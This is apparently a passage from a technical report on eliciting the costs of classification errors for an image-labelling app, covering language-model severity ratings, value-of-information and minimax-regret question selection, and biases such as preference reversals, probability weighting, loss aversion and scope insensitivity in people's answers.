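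Their method can't be used for costs without changes. It measures distance and is therefore symmetric. A version that treated the two texts differently did about as well on real preferences (77.0 percent) but worse on the rewritten statements (73.7 percent instead of 81.1). Also, the tests mainly checked whether the method put statements in the right order, while a cost matrix has to show how many times worse one error is than another.

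### First guesses from language models

A language model can rate all 999,000 errors without getting tired, which makes it an obvious source of first guesses. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* tested such ratings with a Chinese version of van Miltenburg and colleagues' experiment on faulty picture descriptions. Twenty-five university students and several language models rated the descriptions from 0 to 100, with either the picture or a correct description for comparison. The average ratings with the picture were as follows, with lower numbers meaning worse errors:

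| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Colour | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 35 |

People rated a wrong colour as much worse than a wrong age, but GPT-4o rated them about equally bad. Two DeepSeek models, which received only text, also rated colour errors as less serious than people did. Doubao, a ByteDance model, came closest to the human order, but its ratings differed less between error types. The human order also varies. In the original experiment, people rated colour errors worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. All these ratings measure the quality of a description, so they provide little evidence about harm.

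Newer studies suggest that language models are good at noticing serious errors but treat many harmless ones as serious. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models compare pairs of radiology reports. The difference could affect a patient's care in 200 pairs and was harmless in another 200.

| Model | Serious differences recognised | Harmless differences recognised |
|---|---|---|
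| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.1 did better when it found the differences first and graded them in a second step, recognising 69.5 percent of the harmless differences, but Claude did worse with this method, falling to 51.0 percent. These models date from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports the same tendency in a pilot with 100 answers that an expert had also graded. Together, two language models flagged every answer that the expert considered severe, but flagged about five times as many as the expert did. Catching every severe answer means little, because the published rates imply that the expert rated only two as severe. At a lower cut-off, the expert counted eight answers as severe and the models flagged 24.

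Insults are a particular worry because their severity depends so much on culture. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), native speakers rated the severity of 100 derogatory Bangla terms at 2.99 out of 5 on average, while the models rated it at 3.88. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.60, so subtracting a constant from the models' ratings would not fix them.

Human designers can overestimate severity too. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers inserted errors into reports, intending every error to be clinically significant. Radiologists who read the reports considered 71 percent of the invented findings insignificant.

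A model's costs can correlate well with people's ratings and still be too high or too low overall. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the strictest and most lenient models in a test of essay scoring differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. The models also tended to score weak essays too high and strong ones too low, though part of this may be a statistical artefact, according to the paper. If models narrow the range of costs in the same way, they will set the costs of the worst errors too low relative to those of mild ones.

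Averaging several models helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. By the usual formula, ten such judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. Even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five.

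*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assign a cost to each of 15,000 test questions. The models looked at four questions at a time and picked the one where failure would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, converted its scores into costs and compared a sample with human judgments. This method ranks the questions quickly, but the ratios between their costs depend on the conversion the researchers chose.

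A better approach is to ask a language model for ratios and then correct them with people's answers. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked a model how people trade one thing for another, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. They started from the model's answer and updated it as people made choices. On seven sets of choices, the model's guesses were about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. For labelling errors, the designer could ask a language model how many refusals are as bad as one error.

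Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the model for a plausible range around each guess. The ranges needed to be about 16 times as wide for people's choices to have a proper influence. A designer should therefore set the uncertainty independently of the model and make it large.

Language models may be most useful for suggesting which errors people should rate, since an unnecessary question does little harm. But if a model wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless errors, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the radiology reports, people would have to spend 440 hours checking about 160,000 entries. It would be better to have the model rank the errors, and then have people rate as many as time allows, starting with those it ranks worst.

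### Testing the costs that nobody supplied

The designer can test any of these methods by leaving some of the respondents' answers out of the fitting and checking how well the method predicts them. Testing on a random sample of errors is not enough, because the sample can miss the few errors with very high costs. Suppose 100 of the 999,000 errors cost 1,000 and the rest cost 1. A method that gives every error a cost of 1 is right for 99.99 percent of them, and a random sample of 1,000 errors has a 90 percent chance of containing none of the exceptions.

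The average size of the mistakes in the costs can be just as misleading. Consider two ways of filling in the matrix from the earlier examples, with a refusal cost of 2:

| Error | People's cost | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier → Norwich terrier | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gorilla → person | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Edible mushroom → death cap | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Person → gorilla | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3 |

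Every cost in matrix A is wrong by a factor of two, while only one cost in B is wrong. For the photograph with a 99 percent chance of showing a gorilla and a 1 percent chance of showing a person, A leads the system to refuse, which is the best decision. With B, the label "gorilla" appears to cost only 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, so the system uses it. By people's own costs, that label has an expected cost of 10, compared with 2 for refusing. The difference of 8 is the regret, the amount by which a decision is worse than the best one. Matrix A sometimes makes the system refuse when it should give a label, but its regret is at most 1 on any photograph.

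The designer should therefore compare methods by their average regret. This requires photographs for which people have supplied every relevant cost. They must supply two costs for a photograph with two plausible labels and six for one with three, plus the cost of refusing. The matrices from two methods would lead to the same decision on most photographs, so to compare the methods, people need to supply costs only for the photographs on which the decisions differ.

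The held-out answers should cover many errors that are likely to be costly. For example, a designer could list 10,000 errors that might be costly, such as those that involve people, medicines or food and those that a language model rates as severe, and ask people about 500 of them and 500 of the other 989,000. To estimate totals for the whole matrix, the designer would then count each answer about a listed error 20 times and each answer about an unlisted error 1,978 times. If none of the 500 unlisted errors turns out to be costly, up to 0.6 percent of all unlisted errors, or nearly 6,000, could still be costly.

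Holding out single errors also makes the test too easy. A method given the cost of calling a person a chimpanzee can probably predict the cost of calling a person a gorilla. To test whether it can identify a kind of harm that nobody was asked about, the designer has to hold out all errors between people and apes together, as the THINGS researchers did with their 48 objects.

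## Choosing the next question

A designer who has filled in a cost matrix from a few thousand answers will be fairly sure of some costs and very unsure of others. Most costs hardly ever affect a decision, so a question picked at random would usually be wasted. Russell's proposal that the system occasionally ask its designer questions therefore needs a rule for choosing each question and another for when to stop.

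Choosing each question in the light of earlier answers is called active querying. It works as a loop:

1. The designer starts with a probability distribution over cost matrices. In practice this can be a sample of a few hundred complete matrices, each with a weight.
2. A program scores the possible queries and picks the best one.
3. The respondent answers it.
4. The program updates the distribution by giving more weight to the matrices that made this answer likely.
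5. The program goes back to step 2, unless no remaining query is worth the respondent's time.

The starting distribution can come from a language model's guesses, with wide ranges around them. The binary search over pairs of classifiers was a simple loop of this kind. The methods below differ mainly in how they score queries.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the lowest expected cost the system can achieve now, minus the average, over the possible answers, of the lowest expected cost it could achieve afterwards:

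value of query q = minⱼ E[cost of j] − Σₐ P(a) × minⱼ E[cost of j given answer a]

Here j is an output and a is a possible answer.

Suppose a photograph has a 99 percent chance of showing a gorilla and a 1 percent chance of showing a person, and the designer thinks the cost of calling a person a gorilla is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. The average is 505, so the label "gorilla" has an expected cost of 5.05.

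| Output | Expected cost now | If the answer is 10 | If the answer is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gorilla" | 5.05 | 0.1 | 10 |
| "person" | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Refusal | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Refusal is the best choice now. If the respondent says 10, the system switches to "gorilla" and the expected cost falls to 0.1. If the respondent says 1,000, the system still refuses, and the expected cost stays at 2. The average of 0.1 and 2 is 1.05, so the query is worth 2 − 1.05 = 0.95 for each photograph like this one.

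The same answer may have no value for other photographs. At either cost, the system should use "gorilla" if the chance of a person is below 0.2 percent and avoid it if the chance is above 20 percent. The total value of the query is the sum of its values for all the photographs the designer expects the app to label.

If mixing up the two terriers has the same cost c in both directions, asking for c at Russell's 70/30 split is useful only if the answer could be above 6.7. "Norfolk" has an expected cost of 0.3c and "Norwich" 0.7c, so "Norfolk" is the better label whatever the answer. Above 6.7, refusal has a lower expected cost than either label.

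The designer also has to subtract the cost of asking. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) calls the result the net value of information. Suppose the company would pay one cent to avoid a refusal. Since a refusal costs 2, the 0.95 is worth about half a cent. A 10-second answer costs 3.3 cents at $12 an hour, so the question pays for itself after about seven such photographs. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) points out that the designer can also use the value of information to decide when to stop asking.

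### Looking only one question ahead

Scoring queries one at a time can make the program stop too early. Suppose one answer in five is wrong. After hearing "10", the designer should still give a 20 percent chance that the true cost is 1,000. The average cost is then 208, and the label "gorilla" has an expected cost of 2.08. The system would refuse to give the label after either answer, so the program scores the query at zero and stops.

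But suppose two people answer independently and both say 10. The average cost falls to 68, and the expected cost of the label falls to 0.68. Both will say 10 about 34 percent of the time, so the pair of answers is worth about 0.45 per photograph. A program that scores answers one at a time would never ask either person.

Braziunas and Boutilier say that the best plan for a whole sequence of questions is very difficult to compute, so they look only one question ahead. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* notes that looking one question ahead is inconsistent, because each calculation assumes that the system will act right after the answer, but the system then asks another question. For the few errors that could be very costly, a designer can reduce this problem by also scoring sets of two or three answers together.

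### Information gain

Many researchers use a score that ignores decisions and measures only how much an answer reveals about the costs. Uncertainty has a standard measure called entropy, H, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities. The information gain is the expected fall in entropy:

gain of query q = H(costs) − Σₐ P(a) × H(costs given answer a)

If the designer considers the two possible costs of each error equally likely, a reliable answer to whether the gorilla error costs 10 or 1,000 gives 1 bit of information. So does a reliable answer to whether a terrier mix-up costs 1 or 2, but that answer changes no decision in the example.

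Even for a cost that matters, the two scores can rank questions differently. Suppose the cost of calling a person a gorilla is equally likely to be any of the 20 values 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 524,288. Asking whether it is above 700 splits the list in half and gives 1 bit, while asking whether it is above 200 gives 0.97 bits. But the system should switch between "gorilla" and refusal on our photograph at a cost of 200, so asking about 200 is worth 0.67 per photograph and asking about 700 is worth only 0.49. The difference would probably be smaller in a real app, because its photographs would have many different probabilities and therefore many different switching points.

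Unlike asking about whatever is most uncertain, choosing questions by information gain avoids those whose answers are uncertain but would reveal little. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out in *BED-LLM* that information gain also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the truth were already known. In their example, a game of guessing a famous person, the uncertainty about whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is 0.89 bits. Knowing who the person is would still leave 0.88 bits, so the question gains almost nothing. Choosing questions about errors this way would likewise avoid those that respondents can only answer by guessing.

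Either score can take effort into account. *QUIVER* (2026) chooses between asking people to compare two options and asking them to adjust one property of an option. The adjustment takes 15 percent more effort, so the program picks it only if it gives at least 15 percent more information.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, estimate the gain from M samples of the unknown values. For cost matrices, their formula amounts to

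gain ≈ (1/M) × Σₐ Σₘ Pₘ(a) × log₂(Pₘ(a)/P̄(a))

where Pₘ(a) is the probability of answer a if sampled matrix m is correct and P̄(a) is the average over all the samples. With 50 samples, a yes/no question needs 100 terms. Scoring 20 such questions for each of 999,000 error types would take about 2 billion terms before every question.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid this kind of burden by drawing 50 possible questions at random each time and asking the best one. For a cost matrix, nearly all 50 would concern errors like calling a teapot a rattlesnake, so the designer should draw only questions about errors that pass the screening rule.

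Calculating the value of information takes more work per question, because the program has to find the best label for every photograph after every possible answer. With 50 yes/no questions and 10,000 photographs, it makes a million labelling decisions. But each decision is simple because expected cost depends only on the average of each uncertain cost, which means the program doesn't have to repeat the decision for every sampled matrix.

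### Minimax regret

Both scores need a probability for every possible cost. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and several colleagues developed an approach that needs only a range. *RIGA* (2023) gives the usual definitions, which look like this for labelling:

- The pairwise max regret of output j against output k is the most by which j's expected cost could exceed k's, under any cost matrix that fits the answers so far.
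- The max regret of j is its largest pairwise max regret against any output.
- The minimax regret is the smallest max regret of any output, and the system picks the output that achieves it.

For our photograph, suppose the designer knows only that calling a person a gorilla costs between 10 and 1,000. The label "gorilla" has a maximum regret of 8, because its expected cost could be as high as 10, while refusing costs 2. The maximum regret is 4.85 for "person" and 1.9 for refusing, because the expected cost of "gorilla" could be as low as 0.1. The system should refuse, because refusing has the smallest maximum regret.

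The program keeps asking questions until the minimax regret falls below a tolerance. It can choose them with Boutilier and colleagues' current solution strategy. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), this strategy considers only the costs that affect the current best choice and the alternative that could beat it by the most, and asks about the cost that could reduce the regret most. Here those two outputs are refusal and "gorilla", so the program asks about the cost of the gorilla error. Asking whether that cost is above 200 would reduce the regret to 0, whichever answer the person gives.

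A simpler strategy is to ask the question that halves the widest cost range. Choosing this question requires no regret calculation. Here the first question would be whether the cost is above 505, and after a "no" the minimax regret would still be 1.9. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that this strategy reduced true regret more slowly than the current solution strategy.

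Those calculations can be very heavy. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) says that computing minimax regret directly is often infeasible when there are complex decisions to choose from. Labelling is an easier case. If each cost has its own upper and lower limit, then for any two different outputs

pairwise max regret of j against k = Σᵢ P(i) × (upper limit of c(i,j) − lower limit of c(i,k))

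A photograph with three plausible labels has four possible outputs, including refusal, so there are only 12 of these sums to compute. When an answer compares two errors, the limits on their costs depend on each other, and computing each sum then means solving a small optimisation problem.

The method treats every answer as certain, so one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true cost, as in the search by number of terrier mix-ups. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) therefore replaces the worst possible regret with the expected regret, which uses the probabilities again.

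### Decision-focused experiments

Statisticians face a similar choice when they decide which experiment to run next. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, consider a planner who predicts a list of costs, such as travel times on different routes, and then chooses the cheapest plan. Several prediction models still fit the data, and the planner wants to run the experiment on which they disagree most. Wan and colleagues compare three measures of disagreement:

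- the distance between the predicted costs, which is easy to calculate but ignores the decision
- the extra cost of acting on one model's prediction when another is right, which usually takes too long to calculate
- the distance between the predictions after scaling each list to length 1, which is their own proposal

Scaling makes sense because the unit of cost doesn't affect the choice of plan, just as it doesn't affect labelling decisions. Wan and colleagues prove that their measure lets the planner stop earlier than the plain distance does if there is a clear gap between the best models and the rest. In tests on heart-disease diagnosis and on assigning jobs to language models, using the measure led to equally good decisions with substantially less data.

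In the photo example, multiplying the expected costs (10, 4.95, 2) by seven gives a list whose plain distance from the original is 68. After scaling, the distance is 0. But scaling doesn't remove every irrelevant difference. If the terrier mix-up might cost either 1 or 2, the expected costs of "Norfolk", "Norwich" and refusal are either (0.3, 0.7, 2) or (0.6, 1.4, 2). These two lists are still 0.29 apart after scaling, although "Norfolk" is the best label in both.

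A labelling program only has to compare a few numbers to find the best label. It can therefore calculate the extra cost of a wrong decision directly, so its designer doesn't need this shortcut.

### Savings over random questions

Most of the evidence that active querying reduces the number of questions needed comes from simulated respondents, whose true preferences the researchers know. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), two active methods always predicted a simulated respondent's choices better than random questioning did, as long as the respondent's preferences stayed the same.

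Merker and colleagues improved on ordinary active querying in simulations where a robot had already learned some preferences from demonstrations, but the demonstrations had neglected one or two things, such as how far to stay from a person. They made the robot's starting distribution flat for whatever the demonstrations had neglected, which steered its questions toward those things. The resulting behaviour scored 13.0 percent higher than with ordinary active querying after five questions and 11.3 percent higher after ten.

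Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) ran the best test on real people, reported in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They asked 193 online workers to compare policies for giving scarce hospital beds to COVID-19 patients. The 25 policies differed in such things as life-years saved and survival at different ages. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the algorithm and ten random ones, in either order. The researchers then worked out the best policy for that person from each set of answers and asked which of the two the person preferred. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the other.

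That is a real but modest advantage, and the study doesn't show how many random questions would have done as well as the ten chosen ones. Its scoring rule would also suit error costs poorly. The program picks the question whose least helpful answer would most improve the worst case. In the gorilla example, the least helpful answer to "Is the cost above 200?" is "yes", which leaves the highest possible cost at 1,000 and the best guarantee at 2, the cost of refusal. No other threshold would do better, so asking about this cost has no value under the rule.

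Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a simulated robot how to carry a mug. The better starting distribution and a short explanation of what the robot was unsure about each significantly improved the result, and they worked best together. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers had told participants what the robot should do, so the study shows how well people can convey preferences they have been given, whereas respondents who judge labelling errors have to work out their own preferences.

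An explanation can also narrow people's attention too much. One participant wasn't sure how to weigh the named feature against the others. In the simulations, respondents who considered only that feature gave no information about its weight relative to the rest. A designer who tells respondents to concentrate on insult may learn a lot about insults but nothing about how they compare with danger.

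### When respondents change their minds

Active querying uses earlier answers to choose later questions, so answers that no longer reflect what a person thinks can lead it to choose poor questions. Keswani and colleagues tested this in their 2024 simulations. Each simulated respondent compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need a kidney, by adding up weighted features. The program had up to 50 questions to learn the weights, which the researchers changed partway through.

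In one test with five features, respondents switched after ten questions to using only their most important feature. The better of the two active methods, which uses information gain, overtook random questions again within about ten more questions. When there were ten features and the switch came after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method did better than random questions for the rest of the test, and sometimes they did worse.

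Active querying also had a smaller advantage when the program's model of the respondent's preferences was less accurate. The program assumed a weighted sum, but some simulated respondents used if-then rules, combinations of features, or information that the program didn't have. A program that adds up insult and audience when people care about the combination would have the same problem.

The information-gain method still outperformed random questions when the noise came from occasional slips between two nearly equal options. It had almost no advantage when the noise came from weights that varied from one question to the next.

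Real people's answers change. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people to choose between kidney patients in three to five sessions, repeating some of the pairs. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. If 6 percent of answers to the gorilla question were wrong, its value would fall from 0.95 to 0.65 per photograph, and at 20 percent it would fall to zero. Some people also changed how they decided, for instance by considering fewer features in later sessions. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people formed and revised their views while answering.

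People were least consistent on the hardest pairs, where their own weights gave both patients nearly the same score. This could be a problem for active querying, because one of the two methods in the 2024 simulations is designed to choose such pairs. But the 2025 study chose most of its pairs at random, so it doesn't show how an active method would have performed with the same people. Johnston and colleagues' result offers some evidence that active querying can work on moral questions, at least in a single sitting that lasts six or seven minutes on average.

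The 2024 paper suggests ignoring a respondent's first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. A designer could also choose every tenth question at random. If the program's predictions are much worse on those questions than on the ones it chose, its model is probably wrong.

Another remedy is to let people say that they can't decide. Flanigan and Si simulated respondents who had to choose even when they were torn or indifferent. In those cases, the respondents flipped a coin, went by their top priority or favoured people like themselves. The weights learned from their answers were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these weights were nearly as good as the best ones on average, but in the worst case they lost 17 to 39 percent of what was at stake.

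When respondents could answer "undecided" and the program used that answer, it learned the weights accurately in about 25 questions in one typical setting. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices and 0.34 when the program discarded the undecided answers. "Undecided" is informative because it suggests that the respondent finds the two options about equally bad. A respondent who cannot choose between one insult and 512 terrier mix-ups has nearly given the ratio between the weights of those two errors. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might also say "undecided" to save effort.

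Single comparisons cannot reveal some views. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a person mainly wants benefits shared equally between two people but slightly favours the one who is family. Whether a decision makes the shares more equal depends on the other decisions, so the person's answers to single questions reveal only the preference for family. The program then always favours the family member, which is close to the worst possible policy for someone who wants equality. The same would happen to a respondent who wants errors spread evenly across ethnic groups, and no choice of next question would prevent it.

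### Questions written by language models

The program described so far picks questions from a ready-made list, but a language model can write new ones. In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues had a language model interview people about their preferences on topics including reading recommendations and moral judgments. The answers were often more informative than instructions the people wrote themselves.

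Choudhury and colleagues combined this idea with information gain. In a game of 20 Questions, their program has a language model list possible solutions, then removes those that contradict earlier answers. The model then writes several questions, and the program asks the one with the highest information gain. The program's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher on average than when the model chose its own questions. Even GPT-4o often suggested solutions that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too early. A designer should therefore keep the distribution over cost matrices in an ordinary program and use the language model only to write the questions.

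The answers in these tests seem to have come from language models too. *TO-GATE* (2025) and *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) both train models to ask better questions and rely on simulated users. *TO-GATE* acknowledges that eliciting preferences from real people could be somewhat different.

In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 people judged direct answers and curious follow-up questions, with GPT-5.5 writing the questions. They mostly preferred the direct answers, but were most open to follow-up questions when the topic was advice, a dilemma or creative work. This suggests that a photo app should not interrupt its users with questions about error costs, though this concern applies less to paid respondents, who have agreed to answer them. The study did not measure whether a language model's questions lead to more accurate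 costs, so Li and colleagues' experiments are still the most relevant evidence from people on that point.

Language models may help most at the start, by finding out what people care about. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in their own words how a system should behave, and asking for reasons as they make comparisons. Someone who says "never call a person an animal" has identified a group of costly errors that the designer may have missed. The program can then use ordinary comparisons to find out how costly those errors are.

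### Asking many people at once

A company with 500 respondents has to send out questions in batches and update the distribution when the answers come back, because otherwise 499 people would wait while one answers. Rating the 90,000 errors from the screening example takes 250 hours if people answer one at a time. In batches of 1,000, with each person answering two questions per batch, it takes 90 rounds of 20 seconds, or half an hour.

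The program has to score a batch of queries as a whole, because the 1,000 queries with the highest individual scores may overlap. Asking a second person about the gorilla error adds nothing if answers are reliable and people agree, but if one answer in five is wrong, the question is only worth asking if a second person answers it too. The program can build the batch by picking the best query, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. For ten yes/no questions, it can check all 1,024 possible combinations of answers. A hundred questions have about 10³⁰ combinations, so it would have to use a random sample.

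Asking questions in batches also loses some of the benefit of adapting. Johnston and colleagues report that in earlier simulations, choosing questions one at a time led to better recommendations than choosing them all in advance. They kept this benefit in their study by calculating the best next question beforehand for every possible series of answers, so the website could show it immediately. With three possible answers to each of ten questions, this meant solving about 29,500 problems. The number of problems triples with each extra question, so 20 questions would require solving about 1.7 billion.

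With many respondents, the program also has to separate uncertainty about one person's costs from differences between people. It can do this by giving each person a separate cost matrix and learning how much the matrices vary. Suppose half the respondents sincerely say that labeling a person as a gorilla costs 10 and the other half say 1,000. A program that treats the difference as noise will estimate a cost near 505, which nobody gave, and its uncertainty about that estimate will shrink with every answer.

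## Biases and inconsistency in the answers

People can disagree about the cost of an error, but they can also misstate their own views. Some of these mistakes are random. Someone who thinks one error is 1,000 times as bad as another may say 250 times today and 4,000 times next week. Other mistakes are biases, which push most people's answers in the same direction.

Asking more people, or asking the same people again, reduces only random mistakes. If single answers are typically off by a factor of 4 in either direction, the combined answer of 100 people is typically off by a factor of 4^(1/√100), or about 1.15. But if the wording of the question doubles everyone's answer, the combined answer will still be twice as high as it should be.

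The designer should combine ratios with the median or the geometric mean (for n answers, the nth root of their product). Suppose the true ratio is 1,000 and two people miss it by a factor of four in opposite directions, answering 250 and 4,000. The geometric mean of their answers is 1,000, but the ordinary mean is 2,125, so using the ordinary mean turns random mistakes into an upward bias.

### Changed answers and circular answers

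Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies had 52 people. Three of its repeated pairs of patients had an obvious answer and three divided opinion. People departed from their usual answer at most 1 percent of the time on the obvious pairs and 12 to 14 percent of the time on the divisive ones. Given how much people varied, two answers from the same person to a divisive pair would differ about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any repeated pair.

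Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. They also had to confirm each choice on a separate screen, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. As in the 2025 kidney study, answers changed most when the choice was close. That is partly reassuring for error costs, because misordering two almost equally bad errors does little harm.

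Some of the changes may be real changes of mind. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 percent of all possible pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people and 89 percent for models of an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule. In the 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues found that the models of a person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. If someone has changed their mind, averaging their old and new answers gives a view they may never have held.

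Answers can also be circular: A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. No set of costs fits such answers, but random slips produce them quite often. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each answer has a chance e of being wrong. A circle appears if only the A–C answer is wrong or if only the A–C answer is right, so

chance of a circle = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If people slip on 14 percent of comparisons, about 12 percent of triads will be circular, compared with 25 percent if they guess at random. A designer who finds 12 percent therefore has no evidence of any cause other than slips.

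*Transitivity in health utility measurement* looked for circular preferences between states of health, such as different numbers of days per week with migraine. It used a balanced set of states so that random slips were unlikely to produce more circles in one direction than the other. It did not find a substantial number of people with circular preferences, or a significant difference between the two directions. The participants were students, many of whom had never experienced migraine, and the study compared few states, but the result suggests that circular answers are mostly noise. If so, repeating the questions should help. When slips are independent, taking the majority of three answers reduces a 15 percent slip rate to about 6 percent.

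### Choosing and pricing

The classic evidence of bias comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One bet was safe, such as a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. People chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately.

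Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. If the inconsistencies were random, the opposite pattern should have been about as common, but it was much rarer:

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price, imaginary bets, 173 people | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying price, imaginary bets, 66 people | 27.1% | 12.7% |
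| Selling price, real bets, 14 people | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so the odds influence them more.

Repeating the questions did not remove the inconsistency. In the third experiment, people made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He priced the first bet at 400 points every time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

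People could price a labelling error as an amount of money or a number of refusals. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in earlier work that when people dislike a bet, the amount they could lose has the most influence on their price. Asking for prices would therefore probably raise the cost people state for errors that rarely do harm but could do a great deal of it. Calling a death cap edible is one such error, because most people who photograph a mushroom don't eat it.

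Buying prices are a partial remedy. They reduced the gap between the two kinds of reversal from 39 percentage points to 14, although the total reversal rate only fell from 46 to 40 percent. Much of the bias became noise, which the designer can reduce by asking more people. For errors, the designer would ask for the most a respondent would pay to prevent an error instead of the least they would accept to put up with it.

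### Small probabilities and losses

Refusal thresholds and standard gambles depend on how people judge small risks. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people treat a probability p of a loss as if it were

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

According to this formula, a 0.1 percent risk has the same influence on a decision as a 0.8 percent risk should have.

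Suppose a respondent thinks that labeling a person a gorilla is 500 times as bad as a refusal. The respondent should accept the label "gorilla" as long as the chance that the image shows a person is at most 0.2 percent. A respondent who overweights small probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman's formula predicts would stop at about 0.012 percent. If a refusal costs 2, the designer would then calculate a cost of about 16,000 for the error instead of 1,000. The formula is less reliable for risks this small, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to probabilities of 1 percent or more. Some people may instead treat a 0.01 percent risk as zero, which would make the calculated cost far too low.

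Loss aversion pushes the cost of severe errors up as well. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people count a loss about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. If the respondent thinks of refusal as the starting point, a correct label is a gain of 2 and the gorilla error is a loss of 998. The respondent is then indifferent when

2 × (1 − q) = 2.25 × 998 × q

This gives q = 0.089 percent and a calculated cost of about 2,250, even if the respondent judges probabilities perfectly.

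A designer can avoid tiny probabilities by using intermediate errors, each about three times as bad as the last. Six steps cover a ratio of 729. By the formula, the six steps together would overstate that ratio by a factor of about 1.6, compared with nearly 20 for a single gamble. But loss aversion inflates each step from a ratio of 3 to 5.5, so after six steps a ratio of 729 comes out as nearly 28,000.

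The designer therefore has to deal with loss aversion first. One way is to describe a correct label as what the user expects, then ask people to compare a chance of one error with a chance of another. Every error then counts as a loss, so the loss aversion factor of 2.25 applies to both sides and cancels out.

Researchers can also correct the answers afterwards. In 2001, the economists Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker applied Tversky and Kahneman's estimates to two kinds of gamble question that should give the same values but usually don't. The correction removed the discrepancy. This is good evidence for correcting averages, but one person's weighting can differ a lot from the typical one.

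### Large numbers

Questions about quantities avoid small probabilities, but people often give little weight to the quantity, as in the European and Japanese disability surveys. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so the value per bird fell from 4 cents to about 0.04 cents.

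This bias makes the more numerous error look too mild. Suppose a respondent's sense of harm grows only with the square root of the number of errors. If one insult is really as bad as 1,000 terrier mix-ups, the respondent will say it is as bad as a million. If the designer instead asks what the company should pay to prevent 10,000 mix-ups and divides the answer by 10,000, the estimated cost of each mix-up will be a hundred times too low.

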